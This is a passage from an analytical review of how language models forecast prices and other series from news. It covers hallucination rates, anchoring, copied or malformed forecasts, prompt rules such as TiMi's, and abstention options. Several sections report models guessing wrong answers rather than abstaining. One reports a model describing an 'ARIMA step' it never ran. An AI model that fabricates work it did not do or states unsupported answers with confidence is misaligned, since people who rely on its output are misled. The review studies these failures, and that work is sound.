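$$0.15 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.85 \times 0.6^2 = 0.33$$

A general-purpose language model may give a specific answer even when the text contains none, because its other training has accustomed it to giving specific answers. Inferring a text's implications is also closer to answering an exam question than to forecasting a probability, since the model has to decide how large an effect will be and how long it will last. Training on Brier scores would teach a model to express doubt, because the honest probability always gives the best expected score. Without relying on such training, some prompts address the problem by explicitly allowing the answer "no information".

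Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions that a model answers wrongly, divided by the number that it does not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

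Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means about 5 wrong answers and 37 abstentions per 100 questions. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but also the second-highest accuracy of all the models on the same test.

The differences between companies suggest that guessing depends largely on how developers train their models, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. How often a company's models guess can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher than for GPT-6 Astra.

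However, AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall rather than how it interprets text it is given. A model that guesses when it can't recall a date may still interpret a supplied article carefully, and the reverse is equally possible. These figures therefore give no direct reason to expect Gemini 4 Argon to be less prone than GPT-6.2 Astra to reading too much into news.

### Anchoring on figures in the text

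People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an answer closer to that number, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. News reports often contain figures that could have this effect on a model, such as a record price from another year or the most extreme of several analysts' predictions.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models on 50 factual questions with numerical answers. For each question he took the true value and made a high anchor by multiplying it by 1.5 and a low one by dividing it by 1.5. The prompt said that an unrelated random-number generator had produced the figure. The model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than the figure, and then give its own estimate. Jhang measured the effect with an index:

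$$\text{Anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200, and estimates of 310 and 300 would give an index of 0.04.

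The small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost one-for-one with numbers that the prompt had described as random. The larger open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of only 0.04, and the effect was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the index for Qwen3-8B to 0.34 but raised it for gpt-oss-120b to 0.20.

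A low index is only weak evidence that a model will resist anchors when forecasting, because the model may already know the answers to the test questions and so have no reason to move towards an anchor. Jhang's preliminary checks showed that GPT-6.1 Sol knew too many of the answers for a formal test of anchoring. Nobody knows the answer to a real forecasting question in advance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence remained open to anchoring even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist it. If uncertainty makes models vulnerable to anchoring, anchors should affect their forecasts more than their answers to factual questions.

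Reasoning before answering seems to reduce anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), the source of 30 of Jhang's 50 questions, found the weakest anchoring in models trained to reason at length, although none of the remedies it tested removed the effect entirely. Jhang ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, which may partly explain that model's result.

Jhang's results also suggest that models can take account of a source when the prompt describes it plainly. In a separate experiment, models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person. Several models' judgments barely changed when the prompt said that one option was a default chosen at random. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had a much larger effect. The publisher labels in Lu and Zhang's study, by contrast, were only a name attached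 to a long article.

The closest test in forecasting is in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, which gave small models a line stating the current average human forecast to see whether they reasoned from that figure or merely copied it. But it scored the models on the direction in which forecasts should change, not on how close their own probabilities came to the human average. Moving towards that average would not necessarily have been a mistake either, because the average of many forecasters is useful evidence.

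It is also hard to tell why figures in the news influence a model's forecast. The model in Karkar and Chopra's study treated strategists' year-end targets as support for a rise in the S&P 500 within two days. Anchoring may have played a part, or the model may equally have read the targets as a sign of optimism and given that sign too much weight. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change only the targets in the article and see whether the forecast moved with them.

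## What goes wrong when the model writes the predicted numbers itself?

A language model that writes a forecast value by value can fail in ways unrelated to how it interprets the news. It may copy past values from its prompt, lose count, or surround the numbers with so much text that a program cannot extract them. In *NSW-EPNews*, Bi and colleagues counted such faults in electricity price forecasts by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the difficulties in interpreting them also apply to tests of newer models.

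### The electricity price test

Bi and colleagues used half-hourly prices in New South Wales from 2015 to 2024, which gave about 3,600 pairs of consecutive days. The model received the 48 prices of one day and had to write the 48 prices of the next. There were five prompts:

- The prices-only prompt contained the past prices and the dates.
- The zero-shot prompt added temperatures, public holidays and a summary of that day's articles from WattClarity, a website about the Australian electricity market.
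- The few-shot prompt also added two worked examples with their correct answers.
- Two further prompts added a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer, to the zero-shot and few-shot versions. The model had to discuss price patterns, the weekday, holidays and the news before forecasting.

The printed prompts contain a mistake that may have encouraged copying. They label the prices "historical load data" and the next day's values to be forecast "load consumption". Load is electricity demand, which usually varies less from day to day than the price does, so repeating yesterday's values is a more reasonable forecast for load than for price. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt does name "electricity prices" as the forecast target near the end.

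### What the automatic checks found

A program checked each reply for the four kinds of malformed sequence: copying (more than ten values that match any of the previous day's prices, whatever the time of day), a constant offset (at least 20 values), repetition (one value more than five times) and an unreadable format. The table gives the percentage of all replies with each fault.

| Model and prompt | Copying | Constant offset | Repetition | Unreadable |
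|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prices only | 95.0 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 87.4 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot with chain of thought | 53.8 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 51.1 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot with chain of thought | 56.6 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemini, zero-shot | 17.3 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemini, zero-shot with chain of thought | 19.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 36.4 |
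| Gemini, few-shot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini, few-shot with chain of thought | 5.7 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 45.4 |

Bi and colleagues give only a copying rate, about 32%, for Gemini's prices-only prompt. All the rates are averages over four overlapping periods (the whole decade and its most recent 50%, 30% and 10%), so 2024 is counted four times.

Worked examples reduced copying in both models, but they also made constant offsets more common in GPT-4o's replies, up from 0.4% to 5.8%. Some replies may therefore have changed from plain copies into copies with a fixed amount added. The program compared each reply only with the previous day's prices, so it would have missed any answer that Gemini copied from a worked example.

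Asking for a chain of thought reduced GPT-4o's copying when the prompt had no examples, but slightly increased it when the prompt had them. It also made more than a third of Gemini's replies unreadable. This may be due to the more complicated format these prompts required, rather than the reasoning itself. The model had to write a list with two quoted parts, one for the reasoning and one for the numbers, instead of just 48 numbers separated by commas. A stray quotation mark or line break in the reasoning can make such a list unreadable even when the forecast is complete.

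Unreadable replies also hide copying. The program skipped the other checks when it could not parse a reply, but the copying rate is still a share of all replies. Over the whole decade, Gemini's zero-shot replies with a chain of thought had a copying rate of 22.3%, and 30.1% were unreadable. Among the readable replies, the rate was therefore

$$\frac{22.3}{100 - 30.1} = 32\%$$

compared with 14.6% for zero-shot replies without a chain of thought. Among the replies that a forecaster could use, asking for reasoning more than doubled the copying.

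Gemini's copying rate for the few-shot prompt with a chain of thought is doubtful. It was about 1% in three of the periods, including the whole decade, but 19% in the most recent half of the decade. If half of the replies had a rate of 19%, the rate for the whole decade would be at least 9.5%. Either separate runs gave very different results or one of the figures is wrong.

GPT-4o's nearly perfect record on format does not carry over to other tasks. In *TemporalBench*, Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had it write forecasts for four datasets from past values alone. Its forecasts were usable 98% of the time for retail sales and 91% for hospital records, but only 44% for physical experiments and 14% for energy data. The most common failure was a forecast of the wrong length. Bi and colleagues were more lenient about length, discarding surplus values and leaving missing ones out of the score.

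### When is a repeated price an error?

Real electricity prices repeat too. In an example day of past prices that Bi and colleagues print, 54.95 and 36.06 dollars each occur five times. One more occurrence of either would make the real day fail the repetition check. If the next day also contained each of these prices five times, a perfect forecast would have at least ten matches. It would count as copying under the rule in the paper's appendix, which sets the threshold at ten or more. The program's rule sets it at more than ten, so a forecast with exactly ten matches would pass.

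The researchers acknowledge that some of the failures may reflect prices that naturally recur. They could have measured this by running the checks on the true prices of each following day, but they report no such rate. Readers therefore can't tell how far GPT-4o's 95% exceeds what a perfect forecaster would have scored. Some replies were plainly copies, though, including a printed one that repeats all 48 prices in order.

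Copying can also be a sensible way to forecast. *Context parroting* (2025) proposes copying from a series' own past as a baseline for time-series foundation models, and describes it as tough to beat. In Ning and Zhu's more recent study of Australian electricity, the price-only method that beat every model with news was a more refined way of reusing the past, a regression on the same region's prices one, two, three and seven days earlier. Bi and colleagues did not include a forecast that simply repeats the previous day, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4o's copying made its forecasts worse than that rule.

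### Accuracy

The main baseline was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its recent values and forecast errors. The version used here has no term for the daily cycle, so it is a weak baseline for half-hourly prices. The table gives the MAE in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Forecaster | 2020–2024 | 2022–2024 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 54.6 | 66.8 | 89.1 |
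| GPT-4o, prices only | 52.7 | 69.1 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 53.6 | 64.1 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot with chain of thought | 65.8 | 71.6 | 106.2 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 55.0 | 66.3 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot with chain of thought | 53.4 | 68.4 | 103.0 |
| Gemini, zero-shot | 64.8 | 82.4 | 134.1 |
| Gemini, zero-shot with chain of thought | 47.0 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Gemini, few-shot | – | 66.2 | 91.1 |
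| Gemini, few-shot with chain of thought | – | 56.8 | 73.9 |

The table omits five results printed for Gemini because they match GPT-4o's in every digit. These are all three prices-only results and both few-shot results for 2020–2024. The figures probably belong to GPT-4o, because the paper's text describes Gemini's prices-only forecasts as worse than ARIMA on every measure, but the duplicated figures include a lower MAE than ARIMA's for 2020–2024. Without valid prices-only results, readers can't tell whether the added information helped Gemini.

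In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o did about as well as ARIMA in the two longer periods and worse in 2024, when extreme prices were most frequent. The zero-shot prompt had a lower MAE than the prices-only prompt in 2022–2024 and a similar one in the other two periods. Because the zero-shot prompt added temperatures as well as news, even a consistent gain would not have isolated the effect of the news. The paper also notes that the study includes no statistical test of what the text contributed.

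Worked examples cut GPT-4o's copying from 87% to 51% of replies but did not lower its error, possibly because the copying check counts only exact matches. A reply that changes every price by a few cents is not counted as copying, although it is practically the same forecast.

The MSE, which depends mostly on rare price spikes, somewhat supports this explanation. A forecaster that repeats the previous day's prices makes two large errors for each spike, first by missing it and then by predicting it again for the next day. If spikes seldom recur at the same time of day, its MSE will be about twice that of a forecaster that never predicts a spike. GPT-4o's MSE in 2024 was 1.76 times ARIMA's, with or without worked examples. The evidence is only suggestive, because the prices-only replies had the most exact copying but a lower MSE, 1.46 times ARIMA's.

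### How dropping unreadable replies can flatter a model

Gemini's results with a chain of thought look like the best in the table, but they exclude all the replies that the program could not read, which in 2024 were 40% of the zero-shot replies and 57% of the few-shot ones. Bi and colleagues warn that these exclusions, rather than better forecasting, may explain the gains.

Gemini's unreadable replies probably included many of the days with spikes. In 2024, ARIMA and a linear regression both had an MSE of about 393,000, probably mostly from spikes that neither of them predicted. Gemini's MSE for zero-shot replies with a chain of thought was 165,000. To get that MSE on the same days as the other two methods, it would have had to predict many of the spikes at nearly the right time and size, which is less plausible. Days with spikes may also have had more news to discuss, and longer reasoning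 gives a model more chances to break the format.

Later studies handle invalid replies in different ways. *PRICE* (2026), a study of Bitcoin forecasts, computes errors only from replies that contain nothing but valid numbers and have the right length, so it has the same weakness. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tests probability forecasts, replaces an unusable reply with equal probabilities for all outcomes and still counts it as a failure. For electricity prices, an experimenter could score an unreadable reply as if the model had repeated the previous day's prices. Every model would then be scored on the same days, and unreadable replies on the hardest days would no longer improve a model's score by removing those days from it.

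### Faults that the checks miss

Bi and colleagues mention that some chain-of-thought replies referred to an "ARIMA step". They describe sending prompts and collecting text but no tool for running a statistical model such as ARIMA, so the language model probably invented the step. The program still recorded no fault if the 48 numbers that followed were readable and varied enough.

The checks also do not test whether the numbers have a plausible size. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on monthly agricultural data, scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, one language model had a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.25 when it wrote the forecast directly and 470 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. An MSE of 470 means that at least one value was wrong by more than 21 standard deviations, which suggests a mistake of scale or units rather than poor judgement about agriculture. A program could catch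 such mistakes by comparing the forecast with the range of past values, though it would need a wide margin to allow for real spikes.

### Newer models

Current models can reliably write 48 values, but they still have trouble producing the right number of values in much longer forecasts. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, released in mid-2026, on 10,000 forecasts from 20 datasets. The most common horizon was 48 steps. The prompt gave the required number of values more than once and told the model to count them before finishing. The table shows how often the reply had the right length.

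| Forecast horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30–60 steps | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 480–600 steps | 38.9% | 2.3% |
| 720–900 steps | 40.5% | 1.2% |

The researchers cut extra values from the end of forecasts that were too long and padded those that were too short. This allows the forecasts to be scored but may not correct them, since if the model skips a value halfway through, every later value is matched to the wrong time.

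Even at 30–60 steps, where length was no longer a problem, the language models were only modestly accurate when given just past values. On a scale where repeating the last seasonal cycle scores 1 and lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.85 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.97. Four time-series foundation models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Liu and colleagues had kept only series that leading time-series foundation models forecast poorly, so the selection probably did not favour the foundation models.

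Language models can do better when they write fewer numbers and have useful context. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first fifth of an AI model's training run, with its settings and code, and asked them to predict eight later points on the curve. On smooth curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 66% lower than the error from repeating the last value, while the best curve-fitting method's was 62% lower. On noisy curves, the best language model's error was 43% lower than that baseline, while the error of the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison was 13% lower.

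Models may still copy past data when they compute their forecasts with code. In *HEARTS*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write Python programs to forecast health signals. The models often copied past segments, drew straight lines or fitted simple curves. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for a naive baseline.

Models can make mistakes when writing the numbers even if they have nothing to infer from the news. In another part of their experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models a correct description of the future, including the highest and lowest values, and told them to keep every forecast value within that range. With a small tolerance, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the range in 97% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 60%. The description also gave the size of particular events, such as a temporary peak, and GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced all of these sizes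 in 82% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41%. When GPT-5.6 Sol instead used code to edit a forecast from a numerical model, it matched the range in nearly every case and all the event sizes in 93%, and every forecast had the right length.

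## What do the prompt rules say, and what is each meant to prevent?

In *TiMi*, the language model only interprets text, and a numerical network makes the forecast. The language model therefore cannot miscount or copy yesterday's prices, but it can still misread the news. Lin and colleagues print their prompts in an appendix, along with three principles intended to reduce ambiguity and hallucination. The prompts and principles are among the most complete published rules for the task, though what they leave out is also informative.

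### Three principles

The first principle, which Lin and colleagues call domain anchoring, is that every prompt includes a short description of the series. For US chicken prices, the description names the target (the "retail broiler composite index"), the source of the data, the kinds of text the model will receive, the monthly frequency and a forecast horizon of 6 to 12 months. This is meant to keep the model from basing forecasts on text about the wrong subject. A similar description might have prevented the MATS mix-up by stating that MATS was an academic programme. The description does not help a model judge how much a text on the right subject matters. It also contains no past values, so the model cannot check whether prices have already reacted to the news.

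The second principle, task constraints, limits the model to three narrow questions about the series' trend, frequency and noise. A model that only has to name a trend has less opportunity to explain it with invented causes. However, the questions don't cover an effect's size or duration, the two things a model most easily reads too much into.

The third principle, output standardisation, requires the model to choose from a fixed list of answers. This prevents rambling or unusable replies and keeps fabricated facts out of the output, but not out of the model's inference. A model that wrongly infers a refinery fire can still answer "increase", and a reader cannot detect the mistake from that one word.

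### The three prompts

Each prompt has a system message that sets the model's role and a user message that contains the question, the description of the series and the text.

In the trend prompt, the system message describes the model as a "trend prediction expert" whose "sole responsibility" is to select the correct trend. The user message limits the prediction to "EXACTLY ONE" of five answers: "no information about trend", "keep steady", "decrease", "increase" and "multiple". The first, the no-information option, is for text that contains no information about the quantity in question. "Keep steady" is itself a forecast, so without the no-information option, a model given an irrelevant article would have to make a forecast anyway.

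The other answers are less clear. "Multiple" could mean that the series will rise and then fall, or that the text contains evidence for both a rise and a fall. "Decrease" covers both a two-week dip and a year-long slide. The instruction to predict the trend, rather than report what the text implies about it, also lets the model use its general knowledge, and the prompt doesn't exclude knowledge of later events.

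The frequency prompt contradicts itself. According to the system message, the model's "ONLY task" is to choose between "high frequency" and "low frequency", but the user message also allows "keep steady" and "no information about frequency". A model that follows the system message over the user message will choose high or low even if the text supports neither. The word "frequency" is also ambiguous. In the series description it means the interval between observations, such as a month, but in the question it could mean how often an event happens or how quickly the series goes up and down.

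The noise prompt breaks the third principle because it asks for a brief free-text description of "expected changes in noise". It has no option for reporting that the text contains no information, and its three sample answers ("increase in noise level", "become more regular" and "decrease") all describe a change. News probably answers the noise question less often than the other two. For example, Lin and colleagues illustrate the prompts with a text from December 2016 about how the dollar's rise in 2015 affected export prices for meat. That text contains nothing about how irregular monthly chicken prices will be over the next year.

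Even when the model answers "no information", *TiMi* does not switch the text off. The text still helps to select parts of the numerical network, through the weights

$$s_i = \text{Softmax}_i(W\bar{H})$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average of the language model's internal representations and $W$ is a set of trained parameters. These weights always add up to 1, so some of these parts are always active. Training may teach the network to treat an uninformative text as neutral, but the formula does not guarantee it.

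### The gasoline example

Lin and colleagues illustrate the trend prompt with three texts. The target is the weekly US gasoline price. The prompt gives the horizon as the next 12 to 48 weeks, and *TiMi* makes separate forecasts for the next 12, 24, 36 and 48 weeks.

| Text | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Report of 1 July 2019 on Nebraska's fuel prices, with "a dollar decrease in the WTI crude oil price" affecting gasoline and diesel | Decrease |
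| The same report with many typing errors | Decrease |
| Report of 21 October 2019 that visits to doctors for influenza-like illness were above normal in all ten US regions | No information about trend |

WTI stands for West Texas Intermediate, a grade of oil whose price is a US benchmark. Lin and colleagues conclude that well-designed prompts can reduce the risk from noisy or off-topic text. The three answers fit that conclusion, but the example includes no answers from a prompt without the rules, so the model might have dismissed the influenza report anyway.

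Influenza is also an easy case. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about photographs, replacing the correct label with "None of the above". When the remaining labels came from unrelated subjects, both models chose "None of the above" almost every time. In a harder version with photographs of birds and dogs, one model chose it in only 3–4% of cases and the other in 18–34%.

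A text about natural gas, which Americans also call "gas", would be harder for the gasoline prompt. That same week, *U.S. Gasoline & Oil Prices Rise* (Moeller, 2019) reported that natural gas had fallen to its lowest price since November 2016 while gasoline became more expensive.

### Does cheaper crude oil support a "decrease"?

Suppose that crude oil really had become a dollar cheaper. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the effect on the price of a gallon is

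$$\frac{100 \text{ cents}}{42} \approx 2.4 \text{ cents}$$

if the change lasts. The US government's Energy Information Administration uses the same figure in EIA's *U.S. sees largest weekly gasoline price increase since Hurricane Harvey* (2019). It estimates that about half of a change in crude oil prices reaches the pumps within two weeks and about 80% within four. Gasoline cost $2.71 a gallon on 1 July, so the report would support a fall of about 1.2 cents after two weeks, 1.9 cents after four and 2.4 cents in the end, which is less than 1% of the price.

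Even the shortest forecast covers the next 12 weeks, and most of this effect arrives in the first four. In the later weeks, any other influence that moves the price by more than 2.4 cents could outweigh it. Such influences are common, and gasoline had risen by 6 cents in just the week before the report. The text therefore supports a very small decrease over the first month and implies almost nothing about the direction of prices after that. None of the five permitted answers can express this. The model followed every rule, but its answer of "decrease" claims more than the report supports.

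The report was also misleading. As Moeller records, WTI rose from an average of $54.75 to $58.53 a barrel in the last full week of June and reached $59.09 on 1 July. By the same arithmetic, the weekly rise implied about 9 cents of upward pressure on gasoline. The supposed price fall probably comes from a rule of thumb on a Nebraska government web page, which says that fuel prices rise or fall by 2.5 cents for each dollar that WTI rises or falls. An older Nebraska government page, *Nebraska Motor Fuel Prices*, contains the same rule, so it was standing advice rather than news. Whoever or whatever summarised the page seems to have kept only the part about falling prices and reported it as something that had happened.

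There may therefore have been two errors. The summary reported a price fall that was not in the source, and the forecasting model then inferred a long-term trend from it. *TiMi*'s rules apply only to the second step, where the model cannot detect the first error.

A correct direction would prove little here. By week 12 of the forecast (23 September 2019), gasoline had just risen by more than 10 cents in a week after an attack on Saudi Arabian oil facilities. By week 43 (27 April 2020), the price had fallen to $1.77. *U.S. average gasoline prices and vehicle travel fell to multiyear lows* (Hack, 2021) attributes that fall largely to reduced travel during the COVID-19 pandemic. "Decrease" was right for that part of the horizon, but for a reason that no report from July 2019 could have contained. It was also a fair guess without any report, since gasoline usually costs most in summer.

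### Rules in other forecasting prompts

Other researchers have written rules that address the gaps in *TiMi*'s prompts. Some of these rules had already shaped the gasoline summary, because *TiMi* takes its text from *Time-MMD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for which Llama 3 filtered and summarised official reports and search results on nine subjects. The *Time-MMD* prompt tells the model to cite a source for each fact, tag its own opinions "[LLM]", and write "NA" where it finds nothing useful. It also separates facts from analysis, short-term predictions and long-term predictions.

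Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the processed texts by hand. Of the 127 facts the model had extracted, 8 were fabricated. Five of these carried the "[LLM]" tag, so a program could remove them, leaving 3. The model had also discarded 52 texts as irrelevant, but 4 of them contained relevant information. The tag was useful, but the sample is small, and a model cannot tag a fabricated fact that it mistakes for one from the source.

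The gasoline summary had a correct source tag, neo.ne.gov, but misreported the page. A source tag identifies where a statement came from but doesn't show that the source supports it. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* describes a stricter rule, under which the model must attach a passage from the text to every influence it extracts, and the system discards any influence without one. A full quotation from the Nebraska page would have shown the half of the rule of thumb that the summary left out. But a model can quote a passage correctly and still infer more from it than it supports, and checking quotations did not keep unsupported content out of Ning and Zhu's extracts.

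Several prompts tell the model to separate reported fact from speculation, a distinction the tariff headlines blurred. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* tells the model to state whether each piece of evidence is an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess, and to weight it accordingly. It also tells the model, "Do not invent specifics you do not have."

*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) goes further by separating the description of events from any judgement of their effects. The model that writes the descriptions does not see the number series and is not allowed to predict it. It may write that "the household hosted a gathering" but not that this raised electricity demand. Under this rule, the gasoline summary could not have included the phrase about crude oil "affecting" fuel prices. Another part of the system must still judge the effect, and may also read too much into the event.

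*SEER* (2026), a system that searches for events relevant to a forecast, labels each event "Direct" if it involves the target and "Indirect" if it involves related entities or the wider environment. For a gasoline forecast, a change in crude oil prices would be indirect. *SEER* passes only the event descriptions to the forecasting step, so the forecaster cannot use the labels to give indirect events less weight.

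Rules about base rates more directly address the problem of reading too much into on-topic text. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. One prompt in Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues' *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) calls for "the historical frequency of similar events" before the model considers the details. The *Forecast-Dojo* prompt uses the same order, with the stated aim of stopping "a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also has the model begin with comparable events.

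For gasoline, a model could start from how often prices have been lower 12, 24 or 48 weeks after early July, then make a tiny adjustment for a 2.4-cent effect. This works well for a price with decades of history, but less well for events with few precedents. The prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) allows for this by telling the model to rely more on the specifics of a case when it cannot find a good base rate. It also recommends scepticism about announced dates, which helps keep the model from reading a plan as a completed event.

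The last type of rule requires the model to state the time span of an effect. The *Time-MMD* prompt defines the length of "short-term" and "long-term" for each series. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, the model labels each influence with a time span. For example, it classified increased job hunting as a medium-term influence that would lower an economic index. A broad label does not show whether a change in oil prices matters for 4 weeks or 12, and the label is itself an inference unless the text gives a date. But it makes the assumption visible, so a person or program can check it against a known figure such as the EIA's.

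Separating types of content also helps only if later users keep them apart. As Sridhar and colleagues note, the *Time-MMD* files contain a column of model-written predictions as well as columns of facts and search results, and no single document explains which forecasting systems use which column. A developer who loads the wrong one would give the forecaster another model's predictions as if they were facts.

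### Do fixed answer formats lower accuracy?

Fixed formats make answers easy for a program to read, but they may make the model's task harder. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics, science and logic questions, and mostly concerns formats such as JSON, in which a model puts its answer into labelled fields.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free answers with four required formats in ten models, with extended reasoning turned off. Just asking for a format lowered each of the six open models' average accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Among the four closed models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1.2 to 2.5.

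A developer can also enforce a format by blocking any output that would break it. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on the open models and found that requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three other tests. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the disagreement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, so developers probably have to measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

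A required format lowers accuracy most when it leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. When the model had to reply through a function call, which is a set of values for another program, it wrote no reasoning first and solved 10%. With a long JSON format described in the prompt, it solved 34%. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a separate step.

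*TiMi*'s main language model is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model of the kind that tends to lose accuracy, and the trend prompt calls for an answer without reasoning. But choosing one of five phrases is much simpler than filling in a long form. None of these studies tested forecasts inferred from news, so *TiMi*'s loss of accuracy could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

A fixed format can also hide mistakes, a problem that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". The answer "decrease" to the Nebraska report is a similar case.

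### Do models use a no-information option correctly?

If a prompt allows a model to abstain, the model can err by answering when no answer is justified or by abstaining when the text supports one.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested the first failure. They removed the correct answer from mathematics questions with ten options and let models reply "ABSTAIN". Models lost a point for choosing a wrong option and nothing for abstaining. Even when explicitly told to abstain if no option was valid, the nine models chose a wrong option in 10–52% of cases.

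When the right option is absent, a model might choose a wrong one because it cannot solve the problem. Kim and Jung therefore separately examined the questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. The table shows how often six models still chose a wrong option on those questions under each instruction.

| Model | Penalty only | Instruction about uncertainty | Explicit instruction to abstain if no option is valid |
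|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The explicit instruction helped every model, while a general instruction about uncertainty helped inconsistently. *TiMi*'s trend prompt includes the option "no information about trend" but no guidance on when to choose it. These results suggest that adding guidance would help, though they come from mathematics questions, which have much clearer right answers than news reports do.

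Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. This result is relevant to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, but does not refute it. With any penalty, abstaining is the best choice once a model recognises that no option is valid. The models may have failed to recognise that, rather than ignored the size of the penalty.

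*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents the second failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read short texts and judged whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding an unrelated word instead, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

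When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ling and colleagues regard the abstentions as a bias in how models respond to prompts, but that is only part of the explanation. Without the option, the models had answered about 79% of all the questions correctly, so they were abstaining more often on questions they found hard, which is what the option is for. Whether a model should abstain when it would be right 66% of the time depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

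The "Unknown" option had little effect on ordinary questions with four possible answers, where models chose it in at most 7.4% of cases. *TiMi*'s trend prompt has a similar number of options, but it asks what follows from a text, as the true-or-false questions do, so it is hard to predict how often its model would abstain unnecessarily. The *Time-MMD* results suggest that models use such an option freely on unscreened text. Llama 3 found relevant facts in 84% of official reports but only 17% of search results.

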